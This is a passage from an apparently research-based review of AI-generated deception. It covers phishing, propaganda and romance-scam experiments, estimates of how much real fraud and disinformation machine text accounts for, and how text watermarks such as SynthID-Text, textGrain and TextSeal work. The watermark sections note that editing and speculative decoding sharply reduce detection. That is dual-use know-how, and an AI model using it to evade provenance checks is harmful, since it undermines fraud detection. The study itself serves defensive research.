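| Heiding and colleagues | 101 | 12% | 54% | 54% | 56% |
| Reuters | 108 | None | None | About 11% | None |
| Czybik and colleagues | 7,741 | 4.1% (by a person), 3.7% (by a model) | 24.2% (tailored) | 10.0% (tailored) | None |

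The equal click rates of 54% do not prove that AI matches human experts at phishing, though people often quote them as proof. With about 25 people in a group, a measured rate of 54% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 35% to 72%. The experts also wrote a single email for their whole group, offering a research collaboration, whereas the AI wrote a different email for each person. In addition, the links in 11 of the 24 expert emails accidentally displayed wrongly. Oddly, 72% of the people who received those emails clicked, compared with only about 38% of the other 13.

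The control's 12% also depends on the one message used. The researchers started with ordinary spam and made it less suspicious because email programs kept blocking it, according to an earlier version of the paper, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024). A cruder or more polished control would have changed the AI's apparent advantage.

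The test with older volunteers had no control group, so it shows only that some people click on machine-written emails. For context, Reuters cites the security company Proofpoint, whose clients sent their own employees millions of simulated phishing emails. The employees clicked on 5.8% of them. But those emails and the people reading them were different, and the reporters had deliberately picked strong examples for their own test.

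Czybik and colleagues had enough participants to measure smaller differences. Their generic emails did about equally well whether a person or a model wrote them, but one was a fake password reset and the other a survey invitation, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the writer. Tailoring the emails made more difference, and they conclude that it almost tripled the click rate, from 3.9% to 10.0%.

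That overstates the effect, because the groups differed. Everyone who received a tailored email had public information online, but most people who received a generic one did not. The researchers also sent generic emails to about 600 people who did have public information. Averaged across the subgroups, about 7% of these people clicked when the model wrote the email and about 5% when a human did. Compared with those figures, tailoring raised the click rate by a factor of 1.5 to 2.

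The security researcher's tailored emails, which drew on the same sources of information, did far better than the model's, at 24.2%. This seems to contradict the tie that Heiding and colleagues found. One likely reason is that Czybik and colleagues used fairly small open-weight models for the tailored emails, while Heiding and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then a leading model. Neither experiment used a model close to the best available in late 2026.

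More personal detail does not always make a phishing email more effective. In the German trial, people with the most public information were the least likely to click on a tailored email, apparently in part because the model turned long profiles into vaguer messages. Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Engineered Persuasion*, showed 180 American workers emails with four levels of detail about their jobs and found a modest benefit, with each extra level raising the average rating for convincingness by 2.4 points out of 100. Details that fitted the person's work made an email more believable, while wrong or vague ones aroused suspicion. The participants knew that the emails were simulated phishing and only reported what they would do, so the survey did not measure actual clicks. It also had no human-written emails for comparison.

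### A week of conversation

Romance scams involve weeks of conversation, which a test with a single email cannot reproduce. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, had 22 volunteers exchange text messages with two partners for seven days. The volunteers believed that both were people, but one was an AI. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The AI got 46% of them to agree, and the human partners got 18%. Volunteers also reported trusting the AI more.

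In a group of 22, those rates amount to roughly ten people against four. The two partners recommended different apps, one for productivity and one for puzzles, so some volunteers may have preferred one of the apps. The human partners were university recruits with six hours of training who chatted as part of their normal job. Professional scammers have months of practice and might do better. Still, the AI kept up the pretence for a week. Participants sent it most of their messages, and one described it as a very good listener.

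### Whether readers can tell

Spitale and colleagues also asked respondents which tweets a machine had written, and the respondents could not distinguish GPT-3's tweets from those of real users. Even without knowing who had written a tweet, they still recognised most of the false ones as false.

Experience with language models makes people much better at recognising machine-written text. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) hired people to read 300 non-fiction articles in English and say whether a person or a model (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet or o1-pro) had written each one. The majority vote of five frequent users of language models was wrong on only one article. These readers had no special training, yet they outperformed most of the automated detectors tested, even on articles that the researchers had altered to make them harder to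 recognise. Many of their clues came from typical AI vocabulary, but they also noticed subtler features.

So the general claim that people cannot recognise machine-written text is no longer true. But these readers had a whole article to judge and knew they were looking for AI. Someone glancing at a short email has much less text to judge and may not think to ask whether a machine wrote it. The result also depends on the models' writing habits, which may change with each new generation. The readers did not have to decide whether an article was true, so the experiment cannot show whether their skill would protect them from a lie.

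### From the experiment to the outside world

In the propaganda experiment, Goldstein and colleagues gave people an article to read and asked their opinion immediately afterwards. A real propagandist must first get people to open the article, in competition with everything else online. Suppose one in a hundred people who see a link reads the article. Even if it raises agreement among those readers by the 19 percentage points measured for GPT-3, it changes the view of only about one in 500 people who saw the link. The conversational experiments also skip the step of attracting an audience, and few people will spend 14 minutes arguing about policy with an unknown account.

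Participants in the propaganda experiment read only one article on each topic. A campaign that repeats the same claim in many different articles might have a larger effect than the experiment measured.

Phishing trials often leave out spam filters. Czybik and colleagues had the university exempt their emails from its filter. When they tested the emails separately, the filter flagged only one of 3,949, so the exemption probably did not inflate the results much. But these emails came from a training exercise, and real campaigns can be easier to detect when they reuse sender names or addresses.

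A language model can also act as a filter. Heiding and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet how suspicious emails were, and it flagged 97.25% of 363 phishing emails and none of 18 legitimate ones. This filter looks for signs of fraud, so it does not need to determine whether a machine wrote the email. But 18 legitimate emails are too few to show that it would work in a real inbox, because a filter that wrongly flagged 10% of legitimate emails would still have about a 15% chance of flagging none of the 18.

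Most frauds require more than a click. The victim still has to enter a password or card number, and the bank may stop the payment. One of the older volunteers, an 85-year-old retired doctor, told Reuters that he had given his card details to a real scammer the previous Christmas, but his bank had blocked the $200 charge. Installing a free app for a friend made a week earlier is also a much smaller step than sending that friend one's savings.

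Participants' expectations can also affect the results in either direction. University employees in the German trial had recently received a warning about phishing, which probably made them more careful. Heiding and colleagues' volunteers had agreed to receive marketing emails, which may have made them more willing to click.

### Better text and cheaper text

The experiments on single articles and emails are stronger evidence that AI cuts costs than that it improves quality. The propaganda experiment found no clear advantage for AI over human writers. In one of the two trials of tailored phishing, AI and human emails did equally well, and in the other the human emails did better. Heiding and colleagues still estimate that automation could make large phishing campaigns up to 50 times as profitable. Researching targets by hand took them more than 23 minutes per person, not counting the time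 to write the emails.

The German trial allows a rough comparison of costs. The security researcher took 11 hours and 40 minutes to write 100 emails, or seven minutes each. At $10 an hour, that comes to about $1.17 per email and $4.80 per click. The model's emails cost about three cents each, or 30 cents per click. The researcher's emails drew 2.4 times as many clicks per email, but each click cost about 16 times as much.

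If a perfect tool blocked every machine-written email, an attacker who could not afford to tailor emails by hand could still send everyone the same human-written email for almost nothing. Among employees with public information, about 5% of recipients would have clicked on this email, compared with about 10% for the model's tailored emails, so the tool would have halved the clicks. A watermark would have prevented none of these clicks, because Czybik and colleagues wrote the tailored emails with open-weight models on their own hardware.

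In conversation, by contrast, the experiments found that models can be more persuasive than people, but it is less certain that they are cheaper. Insiders at scam compounds told Gressel and colleagues that trafficked workers still cost less than paying for a model, although model prices have been falling quickly. If scammers adopt AI because it wins more trust, a tool that only raises their costs may not deter them. The tool would have to warn the victim or stop the conversation.

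A provenance tool could show a romance scam victim that a machine wrote the messages, which the messages themselves do not reveal. Gressel and colleagues ran three widely used moderation filters on romance scam conversations, and the filters flagged none because the messages look like ordinary friendliness. But a provenance tool would not help someone talking to a human scammer, and even the inexperienced human partners in the experiment persuaded 18% of the volunteers to do as they asked.

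## Measurements of machine-written text in real disinformation and fraud

Experiments can measure how well machine-written messages deceive people, but not what share of real disinformation and fraud is machine-written. That share limits how much of it a provenance tool can catch. If a language model writes 14% of the fraudulent emails a company receives, even a perfect tool misses the other 86%. The share of honest text that models write also matters, because it affects how strongly a positive result suggests deception.

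### How researchers estimate the share

Deceivers rarely admit to using a model, so researchers usually run an AI-text classifier over a large collection of texts and count what it flags. That count includes mistakes. Let π be the true machine-written share, d the detection rate and f the false positive rate. The flagged share q is then

q = πd + (1 − π)f

which gives

π = (q − f)/(d − f)

Researchers usually estimate d and f by testing the classifier on other texts whose authorship they already know. The method is partly circular, because estimating how much deceptive text is machine-written requires assuming how well the classifier works on deceptive text. Researchers could check that assumption only if they already knew which of those texts a machine wrote. The problem is worst when the true share is small. If models wrote 1% of posts and the classifier wrongly flags 1% of the rest, about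 half or more of the posts it flags are human writing. Both error rates are higher for short texts.

One remedy is to run the classifier on texts from before November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. People wrote nearly all of these texts, so the share the classifier flags is a fair estimate of f. But f may have changed since then if people have picked up phrases from chatbots or started writing about other subjects. No similar remedy exists for d, because researchers have to generate their own machine-written examples, and real deceivers may use different models and instructions.

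### False claims on social media

Macko, Anantha Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Speculation*, looked for machine-written text in MultiClaim, a multilingual collection of social media posts containing claims that professional fact-checkers had examined. They trained two classifiers on different data and counted a post as machine-written only if one was completely certain that a machine wrote it and the other was not completely certain that a human did. The share of posts counted as machine-written rose from 0.93% in 2021 to 1.85% in 2023 and 2.15% in early 2024.

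They conclude that models wrote or modified at least 1.7% of the 2023 posts. They got this figure by multiplying 1.85% by 0.93, the lowest precision their method achieved in tests. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are machine-written, and it depends heavily on how much of the whole pool is machine-written. That share was between 50% and 89% in the tests. If it were only 2%, the error rates from the test that gave 0.93 would produce a precision of about 0.23.

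The false positive rate in the tests ranged from 0.25% to 5.8%, so errors alone could account for everything the classifiers flagged. With the error rates from the test on social media posts (d = 50%, f = 1.1%), the formula gives a machine-written share of 1.6% for 2023. Another test's rates give 3.1%, and the highest false positive rate gives an impossible negative share. If we instead treat everything flagged in 2021 as a mistake and keep d at 50%, the estimate is 1.9%. The evidence that the share rose after ChatGPT is therefore stronger than the evidence for how large it was.

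The researchers also tried a method based on the classifiers' average scores, but the results depended heavily on the classifier. The estimated minimum share of 2023 posts written by models was 1.5% with one classifier and 15% with the other. The second classifier had given posts from 2021 an average 27% probability of being machine-written.

The classifiers flagged a larger share of false text than of true text as machine-written. In a set of news articles about US elections, they flagged 3.27% of the fake articles and 2.61% of the real ones. In MultiClaim, they flagged 1.36% of false posts and 0.76% of true ones, but there were only 786 true posts, so 0.76% is about six posts. Macko and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not show significantly more use of models for disinformation than for legitimate writing.

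The most recent of these datasets covers posts about the 2024 US election on X, where the flagged share rose from 0.44% in January to 2.39% in early November. The posts were a general sample, and nobody had checked most of them for accuracy. The share is probably higher two years later, but these datasets cannot show by how much.

### Malicious email

Email provides a better measurement because the machine-written share is large enough that small errors don't matter much. Researchers at Columbia University and the University of Chicago worked with the security company Barracuda to analyze unsolicited and malicious emails from February 2022 to April 2025, using those sent before ChatGPT's release to measure the false positive rate. Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) reports that models wrote 51% of spam by April 2025 but only 14% of emails in business email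 compromise, a fraud in which someone impersonates an executive or supplier, or takes over their account, to obtain a payment.

The difference fits what each kind of attacker needs. Spammers send huge numbers of messages and benefit from rewording them. The researchers found groups of spam emails that seemed to be variants of one message, and Barracuda suggests that attackers were testing which wording got past filters and drew more clicks. Someone trying to get a finance director to transfer money sends far fewer messages and may spend most of their effort finding out whom to impersonate.

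Machine-written emails were more formal and had fewer grammatical errors than human ones, but were no more urgent in tone. Wei Hao, the study's lead author, told Columbia Engineering that attackers were mainly improving the quality of their emails and had not changed their strategies. In TechRepublic's *AI Now Creates 51% of Spam*, one of the researchers said that nobody should be concerned about AI-generated spam for now, so long as it remained text.

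The 51% is a share of messages, so a few prolific senders could account for much of it. It also doesn't measure harm, since a lot of spam is merely unwanted advertising. The collection leaves out whatever Barracuda's filters failed to catch. If better writing helps emails get past filters, models may have written a larger share of the malicious emails that people read.

### Reviews

Estimates for online reviews differ by a factor of ten. *Three percent of front-page Amazon reviews are now AI-generated* (Spero, 2025) gives the lower figure; Spero's company, Pangram, sells a classifier. An EIN Presswire press release, *31.5% of Holiday Shopping Reviews Are Likely Fake, New Study Reveals* (2024), gives the higher one. Both could be right because the samples were different, but reviews are short and hard to classify, and neither number is a sound basis for policy.

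The press release also conflates machine-written reviews with fake ones. Its headline calls the reviews "likely fake", but the text says they are likely AI-generated. Customers can use a chatbot to tidy up their genuine opinions, and paid reviewers can type fake reviews themselves. *Generative AI and the Perceived Quality of User-Generated Content* (Knight, Bart and Yang, 2025) compared reviews by the same people on Yelp and Amazon before and after their use of AI changed. Readers thought less of the reviews in which a classifier detected AI, mainly when the reviewer had no expert badge. The study covers ordinary reviewers who adopt AI and does not measure how many reviews are fake.

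Some sellers of fake reviews use language models. ABC News' *The internet is rife with fake reviews. Will AI make it worse?* reports that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, said some subscribers to the writing tool Rytr had produced hundreds and perhaps thousands of reviews for businesses such as garage door repairers and sellers of "replica" handbags. Amazon told reporters that outsiders cannot reliably identify fakes because they lack its data on patterns of abuse. Such data can expose a fake review whether or not a machine wrote it.

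### A propaganda site before and after it adopted a model

In *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) studied DC Weekly, a site that posed as an American news outlet and belonged to a Russian influence operation. Until September 2023 it copied articles from sites such as The Gateway Pundit and RT, changing little except the name of the source. From 20 September its articles had original wording, although they still matched stories published elsewhere that day and used the same pictures. One article from the first day carried a note that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it. Later articles contained fragments of the operators' instructions, for example to favour Republicans or to be cynical about NATO. The researchers could therefore date the switch to AI-generated text without a classifier.

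The researchers collected nearly everything the site had published and analysed 22,889 articles from April to November 2023. After the switch, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as in its busier earlier months. The comparison leaves out the two months just before the switch because output had dropped sharply then, and including them would have exaggerated the effect. The operators also had a model score articles from other outlets for importance, probably to help choose which ones to rewrite, so some of the increase may come from faster selection.

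The site's subjects also changed. When the operators copied articles, they were limited to outlets that already shared the site's slant. With a language model, they could translate Russian state media and rewrite Fox News stories in the tone they wanted. Wack and colleagues compared articles from June and October using a program that scores how well a statement describes an article. The average score for mentioning guns rose from 0.29 to 0.69, and for crime from 0.61 to 0.83. Both increases remained after the researchers controlled for coverage of Ukraine and Israel.

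Reported average topic diversity also rose from 0.29 to 0.45, measured by entropy, which is low when an article sticks to one topic and high when it mixes several. This figure averages the entropy of each article, so the rise shows that individual articles mixed more topics. The change of sources is better evidence that the site as a whole covered more subjects, which the entropy figure doesn't measure.

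To test persuasion, the researchers randomly chose ten articles about the war in Ukraine from each period and showed them to a sample of American adults, 880 of whom were included in the analysis. Respondents rated their agreement with an article's main claim and the credibility of the website on five-point scales. Articles from both periods raised agreement well above the baseline. The copied articles were slightly more persuasive than the machine-written ones, but the difference was not significant. Credibility ratings were almost identical, differing by 0.012 on a scale from 0 to 1.

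So the site published more without its articles becoming less persuasive. This agrees with the experiment by Goldstein and colleagues, in which GPT-3's propaganda was roughly as persuasive as the originals, and this study has the advantage of using articles that real propagandists chose to publish. However, it covers only one site, whose operators changed their sources at the same time as their method, and the researchers acknowledge that other things inside the operation may have changed too.

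The study also does not establish whether the extra articles deceived anyone. According to Wack and colleagues, the rewritten news probably served mainly to make the site look genuine. The site's real purpose was to plant more than a dozen invented stories, mostly about Ukrainian corruption. Tens of thousands of social media users, including members of Congress, repeated one that accused President Zelenskyy of buying luxury yachts. A provenance tool could have given investigators a useful lead by showing that the site's daily news was machine-written, but it could not have shown that the yacht story was false.

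### Official fraud figures

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counts just over a million complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center in 2025, with losses of $20.9 billion. It is the first of these reports to give the number of complaints related to AI.

| Type of fraud | Complaints | Complaints mentioning AI | Losses | Losses in complaints mentioning AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
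| All complaints | 1,008,597 | 22,364 (2.2%) | $20.9 billion | $893 million (4.3%) |
| Investment | 72,984 | 4,356 (6.0%) | $8.6 billion | $632 million (7.3%) |
| Business email compromise | 24,768 | 135 (0.5%) | $3.0 billion | $30 million (1.0%) |
| Confidence and romance | 23,159 | 626 (2.7%) | $929 million | $19 million (2.0%) |
| Phishing and spoofing | 191,561 | 803 (0.4%) | $216 million | $10 million (4.8%) |

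"AI related" means only that the complaint refers to artificial intelligence. The category could therefore include a victim of a scheme that advertised an AI trading program, even if people wrote every message, but would exclude a victim who never suspected a chatbot. The FBI thinks many investment victims don't realise how far AI was involved. The table of AI complaints by crime type also has an unexplained gap, because its rows add up to about 13,500 while the stated total is 22,364, even though each complaint has only one type.

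Complaints about business email compromise may greatly undercount the use of AI. Only 0.5% of them mention AI, while the email researchers estimated that models wrote 14% of such emails. The two figures are not directly comparable, since most fraudulent emails fail and never lead to a complaint, but victims are also unlikely to report AI use they did not notice.

The figures also don't separate text from audio and video, which text provenance tools would not help against. The FBI describes investment scammers using AI to hold thousands of differently worded conversations and using fake videos of celebrities, but it gives a single loss figure for both. It gives a narrower figure of more than $5 million for scams in which a caller pretends to be a relative in distress, sometimes with a cloned voice.

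The FTC received 3 million fraud reports in 2025, with losses of $15.9 billion, up from 2.6 million reports and just over $12 billion the year before. These totals do not separate fraud that used AI from other fraud. They also cover some of the same kinds of fraud as the FBI's totals, so the two should not be added.

The timing of the growth in fraud gives little support to the idea that language models caused it. Losses reported to the FBI rose by about 64% in 2021 and 49% in 2022, almost entirely before ChatGPT was released. In the next three years they rose by 21%, 33% and 26%. More than half of the losses in 2025 involved cryptocurrency. Models may have made fraud worse than it would otherwise have been, but annual totals cannot isolate their effect.

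### How much honest writing is machine-written

Honest writers adopted language models quickly as well. In *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) estimated the machine-written share of entire collections without judging each text separately. They modeled the word frequencies in a collection as a mixture of typical human and machine frequencies, and found the proportion that fit best. This method avoids accusing any individual writer, but it still depends on how well the examples of machine writing represent the machine-written text in the collections.

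The study analysed 687,241 complaints that American consumers had made about financial companies, and estimated how much of the text language models had written. In complaints from before ChatGPT, its method wrongly attributed about 1.5% of the text to models. The estimate was 15.3% by August 2023 and 17.7% a year later. For press releases on one distribution service, it reached about 24%. Growth slowed after the first year in every type of text the study covered, which could mean that most people willing to use a model had already started, or that newer models were harder to recognise.

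*AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell, Karpinska and colleagues, 2025) used Pangram's classifier to check 186,507 articles from 1,528 American newspapers. The classifier labeled 5.2% of them machine-written and another 4% mixed. Some of the researchers work for Pangram, but a separate evaluation found a false positive rate of 0.08%, which would account for only about 150 of the roughly 17,000 flagged articles. Newspapers with a circulation above 100,000 used AI in 1.7% of articles, compared with 9.3% at smaller ones. Of 200 flagged articles that the researchers read, only seven disclosed the use of AI.

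The most recent estimate comes from Pew Research Center's *How much of the internet is written with AI* (2026), which analysed 490,000 English-language web pages with an open version of the same classifier. In early 2026 the machine-written share was below 10% in every category of page, although in the highest category it had grown from 1.6% to 9.4% in three years.

| Text | Date | Estimated machine-written share | Source |
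|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | April 2025 | 51% | Barracuda |
| Business email compromise | April 2025 | 14% | Barracuda |
| Fact-checked social media posts | 2023 | 1.85% flagged | Macko and colleagues |
| Press releases (Newswire) | September 2024 | 24% | Liang and colleagues |
| Consumer complaints | August 2024 | 18% | Liang and colleagues |
| United Nations press releases | Third quarter of 2024 | 14% | Liang and colleagues |
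| Newspaper articles | Summer 2025 | 9% (including mixed) | Russell and colleagues |

These estimates come from different classifiers and dates, so only large differences between them mean much. None of the studies measured ordinary business email. If honest senders use models as often as people writing consumer complaints do, learning that a machine wrote an email would multiply the odds that it was spam by 51/18, or about 2.8, close to the 2.5 in the earlier illustrative calculation. It would multiply the odds of business email compromise, the costlier fraud, by 14/18, or about 0.8. That would make the fraud slightly less likely, but the change is so small that machine authorship is almost no evidence either way.

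Machine authorship may be a more reliable sign of error than of intent to deceive. Russell and colleagues found that newspaper articles flagged as machine-written were 8.2 times as likely as human-written ones to contain hallucinated claims (details made up by a model). Readers who want accurate news therefore have some reason to care whether a machine wrote it, even when nobody intends to mislead them.

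### Is the fear overblown?

In *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023), Simon, Altay and Mercier argue that fears about generative AI and misinformation are exaggerated. They note that false stories were already plentiful before language models and that most people see few of them. Those who consume a lot tend to seek it out because it suits their existing views. In their view, demand and distribution limit misinformation, so producing more of it would change little. Better writing would not help much either, because producers of misinformation could already write well enough for their readers.

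DC Weekly's history fits much of this argument. Copying articles cost the operators almost nothing even before they had a model. The model increased their output, but readers found the new articles no more convincing, and the operation owed its success to a few invented stories that other people chose to spread. The low share of machine-written posts in MultiClaim also fits the argument, but it could equally be because deceivers had only just begun to use models in 2023.

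These studies do not test the central claim about demand. Wack and colleagues counted what the site published, not how many people read it. None of the studies measured whether an increase in machine-written falsehoods leads people to see or believe more falsehoods overall, which researchers would need to know to determine whether supply matters.

Lucas and colleagues (2024) reply that averages hide the places where the danger is greatest. Languages and communities that get little attention may have few fact-checkers, and propagandists may previously have had no one who could write for those audiences. *Generative Propaganda* (Daepp and colleagues, 2025) offers some support from interviews in Taiwan and India. AI helped propagandists there work across languages and evade detection by both humans and software. The study also found that social factors restrained misuse by people within those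 societies, which suggests that the technology alone does not determine how much propaganda appears.

The prevalence figures are less clear. Among MultiClaim languages with at least 1,000 posts, the share of posts flagged as machine-written was highest in Polish (4.7%) and French (4.2%), neither of which is especially neglected. In a collection of Facebook posts about the war in Gaza, Macko and colleagues flagged more than 10% of the French texts but under 0.5% of those in Arabic, Hebrew and Hindi. Classifiers are often least reliable in the languages people worry about most. For Arabic, one of the two classifiers had wrongly flagged so many human-written texts in tests that the researchers ignored its confident positive results, so the method may account for part of the difference.

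Provenance tools may also be less informative in those languages because honest publishers use models there too. Russell and colleagues flagged 31% of non-English articles in American newspapers, against 8% of English ones. To check whether translation was misleading the classifier, they translated 300 English articles into 12 languages and found that translation hid AI use far more often than it created false alarms. A fake local paper full of machine-written articles also stands out less when real local papers print such articles, although a site where a model writes nearly everything would still look unusual.

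The argument about demand is weakest for personalised fraud, because a scammer who writes directly to the victim does not need an audience that wants to be deceived or a story that others will share. The German phishing trial by Czybik and colleagues showed that using a model to tailor these messages is cheap and effective. Yet in April 2025 models were writing a much smaller share of business email compromise than of spam, so the attackers with the most to gain from a convincing message were adopting them more slowly. Adoption may be more advanced in investment fraud, which has the highest share of complaints mentioning AI of any fraud in the FBI table, but most of its conversations take place in private messages that none of these researchers could examine.

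## Tests of text watermarks

Watermarks are easier to test than the classifiers behind most of the prevalence estimates above, because the provider chooses the pattern and can calculate how often ordinary text would match it by chance. It is harder to establish how much text a detector needs and how much editing the pattern withstands.

### Counting green tokens

The watermark that Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023 is the simplest to follow. Before writing each token, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score. Software converts the scores into probabilities and uses them to draw one token at random. To add the watermark, the software first uses a secret key and the preceding token to split the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. It then adds a fixed amount, δ, to the score of every green token and draws as usual. The lists change with the preceding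 token, so no token is always green.

A δ of 2 multiplies the odds of a green token against a red one by about 7.4. If one green and one red token are equally likely, the green token's probability rises from 50% to 88%. But if the red token has a probability of 99.9%, the green token's probability rises only from 0.1% to 0.7%. The model will almost certainly still write the red token, so that part of the text carries almost no watermark.

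The detector recreates the lists from the key and the text, and counts the green tokens. Let γ be the share of the vocabulary that is green, T the number of tokens in the text and G the number that are green. Unmarked text should contain about γT green tokens, with a standard deviation of √(Tγ(1−γ)). The detector's score is the number of standard deviations by which the count exceeds this expectation:

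z = (G − γT)/√(Tγ(1−γ))

Suppose half the vocabulary is green and 62.5% of the tokens in a marked text are green. A marked text of 200 tokens then has 125 green tokens, compared with the 100 expected by chance, which gives a z-score of about 3.5. Only about one unmarked text in 5,000 would score that high. A marked post of 40 tokens has 25 green tokens, compared with the 20 expected by chance, which gives a z-score of about 1.6. A platform that flagged every post with at least that score would wrongly flag nearly 6% of human-written posts of that length.

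The score grows with the square root of the text's length, so doubling the score takes four times as much text. The threshold is about 2.3 for a false positive rate of 1% and about 3.1 for a rate of 0.1%. If each token in a marked text has a 62.5% chance of being green, a detector set to a 1% false positive rate catches about 89% of 200-token texts but only about 21% of 40-token posts.

### Marks that leave the odds unchanged

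Green lists raise the probability of some words above what the model assigned. Several later designs keep the model's probabilities but replace the random draw that picks each word. *Keyrings and TextOrca*, a December 2026 account by the French AI company Mistral of its watermark, compares this to generating coin flips from a secret number. Heads still comes up half the time, but anyone who knows the secret number can reproduce the sequence. Twelve flips of an ordinary coin would match a given sequence only about once in 4,000 tries.

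Aaronson's watermark works this way. Sander, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *TextSeal*, set out the steps. The secret key and the last few tokens determine a number R between 0 and 1 for every candidate token. If p is the probability that the model gives a token, the software picks the token with the highest value of

R^(1/p)

Suppose a model describing the sky gives "overcast" a 60% chance and "grey" 40%, and the key assigns them 0.3 and 0.8. The formula turns these into 0.13 and 0.57, so the model writes "grey". The key's numbers change with the preceding words, and over many draws the model would still choose "overcast" 60% of the time. This is because the token with the highest score is also the one with the smallest value of −ln(R)/p. That value behaves like a random waiting time that averages 1/p, and each token has probability p of having the shortest wait.

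The detector recalculates R for each token in the text and adds up −ln(1 − R). In unmarked text, each token contributes 1 on average. In marked text, the chosen tokens tend to have high values of R, so they contribute more. If the model has n equally likely options for a token, the average contribution is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n, which is 1.5 for two options and 2.9 for ten. If it has only one option, the average is 1, the same as in unmarked text.

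One drawback is that the model gives the same answer each time someone asks the same question, because the key determines every choice of token. Newer schemes restore some variety, but most weaken the watermark somewhat. TextSeal, from Meta, switches at random between two keys. The detector has no record of which key produced each token, so it has to average the scores from both.

SynthID-Text, which Google uses in Gemini and on which Anthropic bases Claude's watermark, chooses tokens by tournament. According to *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026), the software draws several candidate tokens from the model's own probabilities and uses a key to assign each a number. The candidate with the higher number in each pairing advances, and the last one left goes into the text. More rounds make the watermark stronger. The detector recalculates the numbers and averages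 them, and the average is higher in marked text. If one token is so probable that every candidate is the same, the tournament can't affect the choice.

OpenAI's textGrain, from October 2026, sets an explicit limit on how much the key may restrict the model's choice of words. Xiang Li, the first author of OpenAI's technical report, explained the idea to a Chinese science newspaper (Fan, *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”*, 2026). Suppose a model is equally likely to call the weather warm or cold. Half of all possible keys raise the chance of "warm" to 70%, and the other half lower it to 30%. Averaged over all keys, the chance is still 50%, but any one key biases the text in a direction that the detector can check.

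The limit is a share of the entropy, which measures how uncertain the choice is. An even choice between two words has an entropy of 1 bit, and a 70–30 choice has 0.88 bits, so the key in this example uses up 12% of the entropy. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026) give the full procedure in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*. The software uses the key to sort the vocabulary into blocks and to fill a table with random numbers, with one row for each block. For each token, it selects a column and shifts probability towards the blocks with high numbers in that column, as far as the entropy limit allows. The shifted probabilities, averaged over all the columns, must equal the model's original probabilities. The software then draws the token at random from the shifted probabilities.

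Mistral's Keyrings returns to Aaronson's formula but secretly picks one of many sets of keys for each request, so the same question can get different answers. Its detector, TextOrca, weights tokens by probability to get more evidence from the same text. Mistral used the proof language Lean to check the scheme's mathematical guarantees by computer. The proofs cover properties such as leaving the probabilities undistorted, but they cannot establish how well the watermark survives in use.

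### How much text a detector needs

Rijo (2026) reports OpenAI's results for textGrain in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*. Meta ran the broadest comparison of schemes. Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2026) present it in *TextSeal2*, along with a successor to TextSeal that blends the two keys into one. They had a small open-weight model answer everyday questions, and they compared the schemes at settings that left its answers equally varied, because any of these schemes can score better by making answers more repetitive. Nemecek and colleagues independently tested SynthID-Text on two other open-weight models.

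| Watermark | Who tested it | Tokens | False positive rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| textGrain | OpenAI, reported by Rijo | 200 | 1% | About 80% |
| textGrain | OpenAI, reported by Rijo | 400 | 1% | About 95% |
| textGrain (Meta's reconstruction) | Sander, Fernandez and colleagues | 200 | 0.1% | 89% |
| SynthID-Text | Sander, Fernandez and colleagues | 200 | 0.1% | 89% |
| SynthID-Text | Nemecek and colleagues | 200 | 1% | 39% |
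| SynthID-Text | Nemecek and colleagues | 400 | 1% | 56–59% |
| TextSeal | Sander, Fernandez and colleagues | 200 | 0.1% | 81% |
| TextSeal2 | Sander, Fernandez and colleagues | 200 | 0.1% | 91% |
| Keyrings | Mistral | 256 | 0.1% | 91–95% |

OpenAI's figures are for psychology text, and 1% is the detector's target false positive rate. Results also vary greatly between testers. Meta's reconstruction of textGrain did better than the original did in OpenAI's own tests, despite a threshold ten times as strict. For SynthID-Text, Meta detected 89% of texts and Nemecek and colleagues detected only 39%, although Meta's threshold was again stricter. Meta tested several strengths of the tournament, and its model chose words fairly freely. Nemecek and colleagues used the default strength and a simple detector that averages the scores, though a trained detector also exists. A detection rate therefore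 depends on the model, settings, subject and detector together, and is a rather poor measure of the watermark alone.

Mistral, OpenAI and Meta each tested their own watermarking scheme against competitors' schemes, so their results do not provide a neutral ranking. Mistral found that Keyrings detected more than SynthID-Text, textGrain and TextSeal2 when all four reduced variety by the same amount. OpenAI concluded that textGrain matched or exceeded the others it tried. Meta found that TextSeal2 was roughly level with textGrain, but slightly behind on the largest model. Meta had to rebuild textGrain from its description because OpenAI had not released the code.

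Speculative decoding, a way of speeding up models, can also weaken a watermark. A small model drafts several tokens, and the large model checks them together and replaces the first one it rejects. Most schemes draw the replacement with a different key, which weakens the evidence of the watermark. In Meta's tests, about 37% of all tokens came at the end of a round of drafting and checking. With speculative decoding, detection of 200-token answers fell from 89% to 50% for SynthID-Text, from 89% to 67% for textGrain and from 81% to 71% for TextSeal. TextSeal2, which Meta designed for this situation, fell only from 91% to 89%. OpenAI's method of combining textGrain with speculative decoding reached 84% but made the drafting about 5% less productive. Laboratory results without speculative decoding may therefore overstate how well a detector works on a commercial service.

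Better detectors recover some of the loss. Meta gave more weight to tokens where the model had several plausible options, as estimated by a second model. This raised detection of 200-token answers by 4 to 23 percentage points, depending on the scheme. Without speculative decoding, it brought detection to 97% for both textGrain and TextSeal2.

There is much less evidence for texts shorter than 100 tokens. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) tests a different kind of watermark, for models that pass each token through a few of many specialised sub-networks. The test detected the watermark in 49% and 54% of 100-token texts from two models, and in 25% and 33% of 50-token texts.

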